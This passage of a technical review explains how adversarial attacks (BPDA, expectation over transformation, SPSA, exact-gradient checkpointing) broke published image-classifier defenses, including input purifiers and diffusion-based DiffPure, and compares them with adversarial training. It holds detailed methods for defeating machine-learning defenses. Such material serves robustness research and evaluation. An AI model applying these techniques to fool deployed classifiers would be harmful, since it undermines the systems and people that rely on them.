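Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be both non-differentiable and random, and they expected a median filter to be weak because an attacker can backpropagate through it. In their hardest tests, the attacker had the weights of a classifier trained on transformed images but not the transformation itself, and the best defenses still classified up to half of the attacked images correctly. Withholding the transformation is odd because the paper criticises other defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

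Athalye and colleagues got past such transformations with a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A cleaner g has to return something close to the image it received, or the classifier would start to misread clean pictures. If g(x) is close to x, then g behaves roughly like the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The attacker therefore runs the real cleaner in the forward direction and leaves it out when computing the gradient:

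∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker cleans the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and uses that gradient to update the uncleaned image. Unlike an oblivious attack, this attack accounts for the cleaner's effect on the image.

A hypothetical example shows why such a crude substitute can work. Suppose a cleaner rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. The values 109, 110 and 111 all become 96, so the true derivative is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. With BPDA, the attacker learns that the classifier would do worse if this value were higher, and raises it a little at each step. The cleaned value stays at 96 until the original reaches 112, then jumps to 128. At a budget of 4/255, only about one value in eight is close enough to a threshold to cross it, but each of those moves by 32 after cleaning.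 The cleaned values therefore shift by 4 on average, as much as the attacker changed the originals, so rounding hides the slope without reducing the total change.

The attacker can use a better approximation than the identity function if one is available, and can apply the method to any layer of a network. But the forward pass has to use the real function. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both passes failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. The attack also tends to need more steps because each gradient is slightly wrong.

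Athalye and colleagues used BPDA alone against bit reduction and JPEG compression, and combined it with averaging over random draws against total variance minimization and quilting. They used the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, a change about 1% of the size of the image. The best transformations had kept over 60% accuracy at that budget. The new attack reduced the strongest of them to 0% and made the classifier output the attacker's chosen label every time. Guo and colleagues told them that the defense may do better if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the quilting works.

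Pixel Deflection followed the same reasoning. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) noted that attackers easily get past differentiable defenses by "differentiating through them", so they set out to design one that attackers couldn't differentiate. The defense picks a random pixel and overwrites it with another from a small window around it, repeating this about 100 times per picture, which changes roughly a tenth of a percent of the pixels. It uses a map of the regions that matter most to the classifier to steer the replacements towards the background, because attacks change the whole picture while classifiers mostly respond to the object. A wavelet filter then removes some of the noise from both the attack and the replacements by separating the picture into coarse and fine detail and shrinking the weak components.

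The defense proposed by Prakash and colleagues appeared to work very well. On photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly, the Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the strongest available, reduced accuracy to 4.8% without the defense and 98.0% with it. An iterated version of the fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy to 14.1% without the defense and 83.7% with it. Prakash and colleagues described these attacks as white-box, but computed them on the classifier without the defense. They also left out projected gradient descent, saying it does not scale well to large images.

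Athalye and Carlini used projected gradient descent, with BPDA for the pixel replacement, and reduced accuracy to 0% at 4/255. Their targeted attacks succeeded on 97% of images. Because the defense's answers vary between runs, they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the chosen label in at least nine runs out of ten.

### Random gradients

Randomness alone can also mislead a gradient attack. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) described the defense that came second in the NeurIPS competition. It randomly resizes and pads the input, with 12,528 possible patterns. An attacker who computes the gradient for one pattern may find a perturbation that fails on the next.

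Xie and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the defense. Their strongest attack computed a perturbation against 21 fixed patterns at once and reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 32.8% on images it had originally classified correctly. They considered an attack on many more patterns computationally impossible and doubted that it would converge.

But an attacker doesn't have to go through all the patterns. Athalye and colleagues applied expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and others had developed in 2017 for making adversarial examples that survive changes such as rotation. The attacker aims at the average output over all random transformations t, and since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, a few random draws at each step give a usable estimate:

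∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

A small random sample of patterns is enough for the same reason that a pollster can question a thousand voters instead of a whole country. The attack draws new patterns at every step, so errors in one estimate tend to cancel errors in the next, and the perturbation can't overfit to a fixed set. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the 21-pattern attack had failed because of this kind of overfitting. With Expectation over Transformation (EOT), they reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (8/255), even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times.

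Uesato and colleagues independently reached nearly the same result. They drew one random pattern for each gradient step and reduced the defense's accuracy from 36% to 1% at 2/255. Their starting figure differs slightly from the other study's because they picked 1,000 images at random instead of selecting images that the classifier got right. Neither study attacked the complete contest entry, which included an adversarially trained network.

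Guo and colleagues reasonably argued that randomness makes a classifier harder to attack, because a perturbation must fool it on a whole distribution of images instead of just one. But this only helps much if the images are vulnerable to different perturbations. Two copies of a photograph that differ by a few pixels in width are apparently vulnerable to mostly the same ones.

### Vanishing gradients

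Some purifiers use a generative model, which learns what ordinary pictures look like. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable each pixel value is given the pixels before it. PixelDefend replaces each pixel value in turn with the most probable one within a set distance. For a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels, this takes about a thousand evaluations of the network, each depending on earlier ones. Backpropagating through all of them takes a lot of computation, and the gradient tends to vanish. For these reasons, Song and colleagues dismissed an attack on the complete system. They claimed 46% accuracy against perturbations of size 0.031 with an ordinary classifier.

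Since PixelDefend's output is close to its input, BPDA works against it too. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9% without computing a gradient through the PixelCNN. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

Uesato and colleagues avoided the gradient altogether. Their attack uses simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method that James Spall published in 1992 for optimising functions that one can only evaluate. The attacker draws a random vector v with an entry of +1 or −1 for each input value, moves the image a small distance δ along v and then the same distance the other way, and compares the two losses:

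ĝ = v · [ J(x + δv) − J(x − δv) ] / (2δ)

For small δ, the fraction is roughly the sum of the gradient's entries, each with a random sign. Multiplying by v restores the correct sign of each entry in its own position. The other entries in that position keep random signs, so they cancel when the attacker averages over many draws. The attacker then takes a step and pulls the image back inside the budget, as in projected gradient descent. The attack needs many draws because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and every estimate of one entry contains noise from the other 3,071.

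SPSA needs only the system's output, so the defense doesn't have to be differentiable. Because δ isn't infinitely small, the two test images can fall on different sides of a rounding threshold, which lets the attack detect a slope where the derivative is zero. At 2/255, it reduced the accuracy of a classifier protected by JPEG compression from 15% to 0%. Against a version of PixelDefend at 8/255, it reduced accuracy from 75% to about 10%. The 75% was the defense's accuracy against a one-step attack transferred from the undefended network, which Uesato and colleagues considered the strongest attack in the original tests. They acknowledged that their figures might differ from those for the original PixelDefend because they had replaced its pixel-by-pixel search with a faster one.

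Uesato and colleagues also tested the idea behind PixelDefend, that adversarial examples are improbable images. A detector that rejected any image the PixelCNN rated as improbable caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples and wrongly rejected 1% of clean images. They then added the probability to the attack's objective, so that it searched for images that were both misclassified and probable. The detector caught none of these, and on average the PixelCNN gave them a higher probability than the clean images they came from. If adversarial examples can be this probable, moving an image towards higher probability won't reliably remove them.

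Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, goes further and replaces the input with a generated picture. Its generator G is a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture. The defense searches by gradient descent for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to the input, then passes only G(z) to the classifier. To differentiate through the defense, an attacker would have to backpropagate through the entire search. The designers tried this with no limit on the size of the change, and fooled their most vulnerable model on only 30% of images and their strongest on under 5%.

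Athalye and colleagues replaced this computation with an easier one, which they call reparameterization. If the defense always returns a picture that the generator can draw, the attacker can search among those pictures directly. They looked for the z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where x is the original image, ℓ is small when the classifier gives a wrong answer, and c balances the two aims. The gradient has to pass through the generator only once. The search always found an adversarial example, and the change it needed was on average 1.46 times as large as the change that fools the undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return such a picture unchanged, and the classifier would get it wrong.

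The real Defense-GAN often classified these pictures correctly. Its search doesn't reliably find the closest picture, so it tends to change even a picture the generator produced, which can undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the real search with BPDA and succeeded on 45% of images, which gives the 55% in the table.

That figure is an upper bound on the defense's robustness, because the attack used a rough gradient and a better attack could lower it. It therefore doesn't show that the defense succeeded. The defense also relied on the principle that the generator's pictures are safe, which turned out to be false. Any remaining protection comes from errors in the search, so improving the search would help the attacker. The task was also easy, since the images were handwritten digits, and Samangouei and colleagues had not shown that the method works on CIFAR-10.

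### Is a hidden gradient worth anything?

In the ICLR results, the only two defenses whose published claims survived were forms of adversarial training with usable gradients. This suggests the opposite of Guo and colleagues' view that adversarial training is at a disadvantage because it produces a differentiable network, which is open to standard attacks.

Uesato and colleagues pointed out that anyone can make a classifier non-differentiable by having it output only its top label, which doesn't remove any adversarial examples. A usable gradient also helps the defender measure the network's robustness and run adversarial training, for which SPSA is far too slow. The adversarially trained network they tested kept 51% accuracy against SPSA and 47% against projected gradient descent, which should be the stronger attack if the network's gradient is sound.

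Obfuscation can make attacks slower, but Athalye and colleagues did not count this as robustness. They argued that a system is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to compute instead of one. This seems right when an attacker needs only a few images.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists five signs that a defense may be obfuscating its gradients, though the list may not cover every case. Several of these signs appeared in the defenders' own papers.

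- One-step attacks do better than iterated ones. More steps should never make a white-box attack weaker, so the iterated attack is probably stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. The designers of thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against their white-box attack, but images transferred from another network reduced it to 67%.
- Attacks without any limit on size still fail on some images. An attacker who may change the picture completely should always succeed, so the results for Defense-GAN above pointed to a faulty attack.
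- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack does not. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points inside the budget.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker. Guo and colleagues reported that the accuracy of image quilting hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger, and presented this as a merit.

Tramèr and colleagues later found a clear case of gradient masking in a defense that combines several networks through an error-correcting code. Its measured accuracy was still nearly 40% when the attacker could change each pixel value by half of the full range. That is enough to turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier could do so well. The designers had cited the graph showing this result as evidence that they were not masking gradients.

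### Thirteen defenses that had passed adaptive tests

Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defenses from recent machine-learning conferences and broke all of them, at least in part, using existing techniques. Nearly all of the defenses had been published with an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all thirteen groups of designers, and the twelve that replied confirmed the results.

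ME-Net, one of the thirteen, is a purifier much like the earlier ones. It discards a large random share of a picture's pixels and estimates the missing ones with methods for filling gaps in a matrix. Its designers trained the classifier on the reconstructed pictures. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because its designers had tested it thoroughly, but similar defenses, including Pixel Deflection and total variance minimization, had already failed.

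ME-Net's original evaluation attacked it with BPDA, treating the whole cleaning step as the identity function when computing gradients, and restarted the attack from several random points. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was still 35%, which Tramèr and colleagues reproduced. But that attack computed each gradient from a single random mask, and restarting doesn't help if every step follows a noisy direction. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 masks at each step and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 15%.

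The designers also had a version with adversarial training, and averaging reduced its accuracy from 50% to 32%. The same network reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding the purifier made it less robust. This is probably because the designers trained it against their own weak attack, which doesn't teach a network to resist strong ones.

To find out why 15% accuracy remained, Tramèr and colleagues removed the purifier and attacked the classifier directly. They could not get its accuracy below 10%, although it had never seen an adversarial example in training. Most of the remaining accuracy therefore seems to come from training on masked and reconstructed pictures, and little from the cleaning itself. They also found that on these images the main reconstruction method returns roughly the masked picture it was given.

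Two other defenses among the thirteen changed the input and failed for simpler reasons. One compresses a picture by keeping only its largest frequency components, and its designers claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker changes up to 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues noted that changing 25 is enough to make people read a digit differently. They rewrote the compression in a library that computes derivatives automatically and attacked the complete system. Fooling the system took a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network. The designers had never run an attack through the compression, just as Liao and colleagues had never run one through the guided denoiser.

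Mixup inference blends the input with other images and averages the network's answers over 15 such blends. Its designers reported about 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack that computed several adversarial examples separately and averaged them. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at each step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the network's 42.5% without blending.

Most of these designers knew they should attack the whole defense, but they applied a published attack without asking whether it suited their own case. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand for a particular defense, since one can always build a weak defense that happens to stop any given attack. They also warned against treating BPDA as a general remedy, because it does poorly on functions that aren't already almost differentiable.

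BPDA in its simplest form assumes that the cleaned image is close to the original. In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020), Qiu, Zeng and colleagues therefore looked for random, non-differentiable transformations that alter a picture considerably without changing the classifier's answer. One of their two defenses combines a form of compression with the random resizing of Xie and colleagues. They reported that even 10,000 rounds of BPDA combined with EOT succeeded on fewer than 7% of images.

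A poor approximation does give the attacker a poor gradient, but the claim rests only on targeted attacks. Qiu and colleagues said that their defense would mitigate untargeted attacks in the same way, which doesn't follow, since an untargeted attacker has an easier task. Moving the picture far from the original also blocks only the simplest form of BPDA. Random resizing, which EOT had already broken in 2018, is differentiable, so an attacker could compute its gradient exactly and approximate only the compression. SPSA doesn't need the cleaned image to resemble the original.

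## Do diffusion models make better purifiers?

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN depended on generative models with obvious weaknesses, so a better generator might have made a better purifier. By 2021, diffusion models had overtaken GANs, the kind of generator Defense-GAN used. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, which puts a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. They reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack at 8/255, five points higher than the best adversarially trained network of the same size. Later attacks with the same perturbation budget have lowered that figure to about 42%.

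### Adding noise to remove an attack

During training, a diffusion model receives pictures with random noise added, from a trace to so much that no picture remains, and learns to estimate the noise at every level. It can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until it has drawn a new picture. DiffPure uses only the last part of this process. It first adds a moderate amount of noise to the incoming image x_a:

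x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · z

Here z is fresh random noise, and t*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to add. α(t*) is 1 when t* is 0 and falls towards 0 as t* grows, so a larger t* leaves less of the image and more noise. The diffusion model then works back from x(t*) to a clean-looking image, adding a little new noise at each step, and the classifier labels the result. The classifier needs no retraining, and the diffusion model never trains on adversarial examples.

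Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1 for CIFAR-10, which means about 100 denoising steps. With the usual noise schedule, this moves every pixel value about 5% of the way towards mid-grey and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 on the 0–255 scale. That standard deviation is about five times the largest change an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make to any value.

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images grow steadily more alike as noise is added, but the noise only partly hides the perturbation. In a linear unit with equal weights, aligned shifts of 8 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image add up to 24,576, while random noise with a standard deviation of 41 typically adds up to only about 2,300. The diffusion model therefore has to remove most of a well-aligned perturbation.

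Too much noise erases the subject of the picture as well as the perturbation. In one of their tests, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 increased accuracy under attack from 77.4% to 81.4% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.0% to 89.0%. They also derived a limit on how far the purified picture can be from the clean original. The limit is the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*, so it is smallest when t* is 0 and the purifier does nothing. This explains why too much noise does harm, but it gives no reason to expect the purified picture to be closer to the original than the attacked picture was. Yuezhang and Wei found that it is usually further away.

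DiffPure was also attractive because it isn't tied to one kind of attack. Nie and colleagues compared it with a network adversarially trained against L∞ attacks. That network scored 49.0% against L∞ attacks at 8/255, but only 19.2% against an L2 attack, which limits the overall size of the change instead of the change to each value, and 4.8% against an attack that slightly warps the picture. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% against the same three attacks.

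### What an exact gradient costs

Attacking DiffPure requires a gradient that passes back through about 100 evaluations of a deep network. Training software normally stores every layer's intermediate results for the backward pass, so memory use grows with each denoising step. The output is also random, so the attacker has to average the gradient over many noise draws, as in EOT. An attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step evaluates the diffusion network 100 × 20 × 100 = 200,000 times per image, not counting backward passes. The same attack on the bare classifier needs only 100 classifier evaluations.

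Designers of earlier purifiers with long sampling loops had mostly avoided this computation by using BPDA or black-box attacks. BPDA works poorly against diffusion purifiers because their output isn't close to their input. When Du, Hill and Cai (2026) used BPDA to attack DiffPure in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, the defended classifier still labelled 80% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

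Nie and colleagues went further than most by attacking the whole system, using the adjoint method. This method treats denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation in the opposite direction, which computes the image and the gradient together. Intermediate results don't need to be stored, so memory use stays constant. The gradient would be exact with a perfect solver, but a real solver takes steps of finite size, and its errors make the gradient unreliable.

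Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, checked the adjoint method on SODEF, another defense that uses a differential equation but is small enough for ordinary backpropagation. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the underlying classifier had 53.7% accuracy without SODEF. Adding SODEF appeared to raise accuracy to 57.8% when the attacks used adjoint gradients, but exact gradients showed that it lowered accuracy to 49.3%.

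Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient and uses little memory, but takes longer. The attacker runs the purifier forwards and saves only the picture and the random noise at each step. The attacker then works backwards, reloading each saved picture, repeating that one step with the same noise, and applying the chain rule:

∂J/∂xₜ₊₁ = (∂J/∂xₜ) · (∂xₜ/∂xₜ₊₁)

Here xₜ₊₁ is the noisier picture, xₜ is the picture after one more denoising step, and J is the loss. Once the attacker has the gradient for a step, the software can discard that step's intermediate results and move to the next. Kang, Song and Li (2023) say in *DiffAttack* that they were the first to attack diffusion purifiers this way.

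Du and colleagues measured the memory and time needed to backpropagate through a purifier built from an energy-based model, which cleans a picture by taking many small random steps towards images that are likely under the model. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 purification steps, and this purifier uses 1,500. Checkpointing kept memory use constant but doubled the running time. Even with checkpointing, a 100-step attack on this purifier or a diffusion purifier can take several days.

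The exact method is also easy to implement slightly wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in every earlier implementation they examined. A widely used software library rounds the time of each step, so the backward pass can evaluate the network at slightly different times from the forward pass. Some purifiers guide the denoising towards the input image, and the earlier code ignored the gradient through this guidance. Many evaluators had also averaged over few noise draws because their software processed them one at a time. Kassis and colleagues ran the draws in parallel, which allowed up to 128 per step on CIFAR-10.

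### From 70.64% to about 42%

Lee and Kim also attacked DiffPure using gradients from a shortened copy of the purifier, which they call a surrogate process. The copy removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, so the gradient computation fits in memory. Its gradients are approximate, but they worked much better against the full-length purifier than adjoint gradients did. With 200 steps of projected gradient descent and 20 noise draws per step, DiffPure scored 74.4% against adjoint gradients and 46.8% against surrogate gradients.

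AutoAttack with the surrogate left DiffPure at 63.6% accuracy, while plain projected gradient descent left it almost 17 points lower. AutoAttack is the usual benchmark for adversarially trained networks, which use no random numbers, but Lee and Kim recommended projected gradient descent with averaging for diffusion purifiers.

Kang and colleagues tried to strengthen the gradient, which can vanish or explode over thousands of layers. They added losses at intermediate steps that push each partly denoised picture away from the picture at the same noise level in the forward, noise-adding process. This gives the attacker a signal close to the start of the chain. They reported 46.88% for DiffPure, almost the same as Lee and Kim's result.

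The table shows results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In every test, the purifier ran before a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. APGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Test | Attack | Gradient | Noise samples per step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 20 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Adjoint | 20 | 74.38% |
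| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate | 20 | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Surrogate | 20 | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | APGD with intermediate losses | Segment by segment | 20 | 46.88% |
| Du and colleagues, checking Kang's attack | APGD with intermediate losses | Segment by segment | 20 | 61.57% |
| Du and colleagues | APGD | Exact, by checkpointing | 20 | 42.75% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD | Exact, by checkpointing | 20 | 41.76% |

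For the sixth row, Du and colleagues took adversarial images from Kang's attack, purified each one 50 times and averaged the classifier's outputs. DiffPure then labelled 61.57% correctly, almost 15 points more than Kang and colleagues reported. Du and colleagues argue that evaluators overstate an attack's strength when they count it as successful as soon as one random purification fails. An attack that checks its progress at each of 100 steps has many chances to succeed by luck. If an image had a 1% chance of failing each check, it would fail at least one of the 100 about 63% of the time.

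They judged their own attacks by the same 50-fold average and got 42.75% and 41.76%. With a single purification per image, the figures were 45.69% and 43.53%. Other estimates are close to these. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival diffusion purifier, reports 45.83% for DiffPure.

These differences are less certain than they look. Du and colleagues used 510 images, so the random choice of images alone gives a standard error of about two percentage points. Lee and Kim's ±1.44 doesn't include this error because it measures variation between repeated runs on the same 512 images. Four groups using different gradient methods got results between 42% and 47%, though Kang's result looks too low after the recheck. Chance might explain the exact gradient's lead over the surrogate, but the fall from 70.64% is far too large for that.

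Other purifiers lost more accuracy. Lee and Kim reduced the accuracy of GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier, from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% with surrogate gradients. Du and colleagues tested the energy-based purifier, retrained with smoother activations, and found 49.8% accuracy under BPDA and 6.1% under the exact gradient. As with the defenses of 2018, most of the reported robustness came from a poor gradient in the attack.

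On ImageNet at 4/255, Nie and colleagues reported 40.93% accuracy for DiffPure with a ResNet-50, but Du and colleagues measured 22%. The true figure may well be lower, because Du and colleagues used only 100 images, and the classifier alone got 90% of them right, so the sample was easier than ImageNet as a whole.

### One try or many

Because the purifier's output is random, an attack's success also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. The standard test purifies each adversarial image once, but an attacker whose image fails may be able to send it again, and the purifier will draw new noise. If one purification leads to a wrong label 10% of the time, ten submissions produce at least one wrong label 65% of the time.

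Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that a single test therefore understates the risk. They introduced a stricter score, which Kassis and colleagues also used:

worst-case robustness = 1 − (1/S) · Σⱼ maxᵢ Aᵢⱼ

S is the number of images, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the i-th purification of image j leads to a wrong label and 0 otherwise. One failure is enough to count the image as broken. Wang and colleagues typically allowed ten purifications, reasoning that a login system would block an attacker after that many attempts. Kassis and colleagues replied that many systems, such as spam filters, don't count attempts.

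Using corrected gradients and this kind of score, Kassis and colleagues reported that robustness fell below 17.19%. That figure isn't comparable with the 42% above, because the attacker gets several chances per image. The score also counts some failures that no attack caused, since DiffPure mislabels some clean pictures by chance. In Du and colleagues' tests, DiffPure labelled 89.0% of clean pictures correctly with one purification and 93.3% with 50.

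If every image had the same 58% chance of failing each time it was purified, almost none would survive ten purifications. Since 17% did, the purifier must get those images right nearly every time, while other images fail on some purifications and pass on the rest.

The defender can respond by purifying each image many times and taking a vote, as Kassis and colleagues propose. The answer then hardly changes between submissions, so the attacker gains little by sending the image again. Du's 50-fold average is much the same defense, and its accuracy of about 42% is probably the fairest single number for DiffPure within the 8/255 budget. But one DiffPure run on an ImageNet photograph takes about four seconds on a fast graphics processor, so 50 runs in sequence would take more than three minutes.

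The vote fails against a different kind of perturbation. Kassis and colleagues adapted a method for removing watermarks from images, which changes neighbouring pixels together, producing smooth, low-frequency changes. The attack limits how different the image looks, using a measure of visual similarity, rather than how much each pixel changes. They reported that it reduced accuracy to about 0%, even with voting. *TARO* (2026), which proposes another diffusion purifier, reports that the same attack reduced the accuracy of a newer version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. That test used only 64 images, so the figure is imprecise, but it leaves little doubt that the purifier is weak against this attack.

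Like the guided denoiser, which also did badly against smooth perturbations, a diffusion model trains on fine-grained noise. Every pixel gets its own random value, so the model has not learned to remove smooth changes of shade. This may be the main reason the low-frequency attack works so well, but the attack isn't confined to 8/255, so some of its success could come from larger changes.

Kassis and colleagues also prove that an attack computed through the whole purifier in effect steers the diffusion model into producing pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so the proof mainly formalizes what happened to the guided denoiser, which was also attacked using its own derivatives. It refutes the assumption that the purifier's output must be a natural, safe picture, but only tests can show how much robustness remains.

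### When the attacker knows the noise

Some of the 42% may come from the attacker's uncertainty about the random noise. In 2022, Nie and colleagues found that replacing the random denoising steps with a deterministic version lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this as a reason to add more randomness.

Yuezhang and Wei separated the two contributions. They measured accuracy when the attacker knows the exact noise that the purifier will draw, which makes the purifier an ordinary fixed function. They call this the genuine part of the robustness, and the rest is a residual that depends on the attacker's ignorance:

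measured robustness = robustness with the noise fixed + residual due to randomness

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a purifier built from a standard diffusion model scored 71.9% against projected gradient descent when the attacker did not know the noise and 23.7% when the attacker did. On ImageNet at 4/255, the corresponding scores against a BPDA attack were 63.7% and 29.5%. The paper reporting these results also cites another group's similar test of diffusion purification on CIFAR-10, which found 16.8%.

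Averaging over noise with EOT did not close the gap, reducing accuracy from 71.9% to only 59.3%. EOT had worked much better against random resizing, where the weaknesses change little from one draw to the next. For the diffusion purifier, Yuezhang and Wei computed the best perturbation under two different noise draws and found an average correlation of only 0.08 between them. Averaging the gradient over many draws raised the correlation with the best perturbation for a particular draw to 0.17. They describe EOT as a kind of transfer attack, since the attacker optimises against the average purifier but then attacks it under a single noise draw.

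Their measurements of the purifier's output support the same conclusion. Changing the noise while keeping the input fixed affected the output about 170 times as much as changing the input within the attack budget while keeping the noise fixed. The purifier shrank a neighbourhood of slightly altered images to about a quarter of its original radius when the noise was fixed, but when the noise varied, the outputs spread over a region more than three times as wide as the inputs.

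The genuine part of the robustness comes from shrinking perturbations. If the purifier reduces a perturbation to a quarter of its size, fewer perturbed images cross the boundary into another class. Adding more noise shrinks perturbations further. With 10 noise steps, random perturbations kept 55% of their size, and accuracy was 0.1% when the attacker knew the noise. With 100 steps, they kept 23% and accuracy was 23.7%, and with 150 steps they kept 20% and accuracy was 35.3%. Yuezhang and Wei found that one curve fitted the relation between shrinking and accuracy across several diffusion samplers, and they trace its shape to how large a change the classifier itself can withstand. More noise also removes more detail from clean images.

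Whether the residual counts as real protection depends on the attacker. A purifier can draw fresh random numbers for every image, and an outsider can't normally predict them, so 23.7% underestimates the robustness of a system in use. But the residual is less dependable than the genuine part, because a better attack reduces it. Yuezhang and Wei's averaged attack left 59.3% accuracy, and they predict that averaging over many more draws would align the attack better and lower accuracy further. Du and colleagues' exact attack left another purifier of the same general type at 41.6% with one purification per image.

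### Compared with adversarial training

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer purifier and compares it with both DiffPure and adversarial training. NADD adds much more noise than DiffPure. That much noise would normally destroy the picture, so NADD pulls each partly denoised picture towards a point near the input image. The point lies at a random distance within a set range, far enough away that the purifier doesn't copy the perturbation and close enough to keep the subject. The pull stops before the last denoising steps. When it didn't, accuracy under attack was close to zero because the purifier rebuilt the perturbation.

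Nguyen and colleagues compared a diffusion purifier with three adversarially trained networks of the same size on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under projected gradient descent with averaging over 20 noise draws, the purifier reached 59.5% accuracy and the networks reached 65.0% to 66.0%. Under AutoAttack, the purifier reached 71.1% and the networks 61.0% to 63.4%. The ranking reverses because projected gradient descent is the stronger attack on the randomized purifier, while AutoAttack is stronger on the networks, which use no randomness.

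A fairer comparison takes the lower score for each defense. Adversarial training then scores 61% to 63%, NADD 59.5% and DiffPure 42% to 47%. With a larger classifier, adversarial training reaches about 66% and NADD 60%. NADD labels about 90% of clean images correctly, about two points more than the smaller adversarially trained networks. But NADD's score comes from its own designers, who left attacks tailored to their method for future work, and DiffPure's score also looked good at that stage.

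The NADD paper also claims a record robust accuracy of 44.2% on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained network in its table. That result was measured only with AutoAttack, which overstated NADD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 11 points. DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet was 19 points lower under Du's exact attack than in the original AutoAttack evaluation. If NADD lost half as much as DiffPure did, it would fall behind adversarial training on ImageNet too.

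NADD does answer the practical objection that diffusion purifiers are slow. It purifies an ImageNet photograph in 1.1 seconds, compared with 4.1 for DiffPure and 47 for an eight-pass purifier that Lee and Kim proposed. It also uses 38 noise levels instead of 1,000, which allows a full backward pass, so outside researchers can test it with exact gradients using much less compute.

Diffusion purifiers look better against L2 attacks. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues originally reported 78.6% robust accuracy for DiffPure, and Lee and Kim measured 79.5% under their stronger attack. Using exact gradients, Du and colleagues measured 70.0% with one purification and 77.7% with 50. Networks adversarially trained for L2 attacks scored 77% to 79% under AutoAttack. The original claim therefore nearly holds for L2 attacks, and the same purifier works against both kinds of attack.

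A purifier's robustness also depends on its diffusion model's training data. Du and colleagues protected the CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on photographs of food. With 50 purifications, the classifier kept 82.8% accuracy on clean images but only 7.7% under attack at 8/255. With a diffusion model trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures, it kept 37.9% under attack, slightly more than the 35.5% with a model trained on CIFAR-10 itself. A service that receives unfamiliar pictures may therefore get much less protection than the benchmarks suggest, even if its accuracy on clean images looks acceptable.

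## Can a denoiser come with a guarantee?

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certified defense gives a lower bound by calculating a distance for each image and proving that no change smaller than that distance can alter the answer. By 2019, randomized smoothing was the only certified defense that had worked on ImageNet. Lécuyer and colleagues had introduced it as PixelDP, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then worked out exactly how large the guaranteed distance can be.

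### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs f on all the copies, and returns the most common label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 is about 128 on the 0–255 scale.

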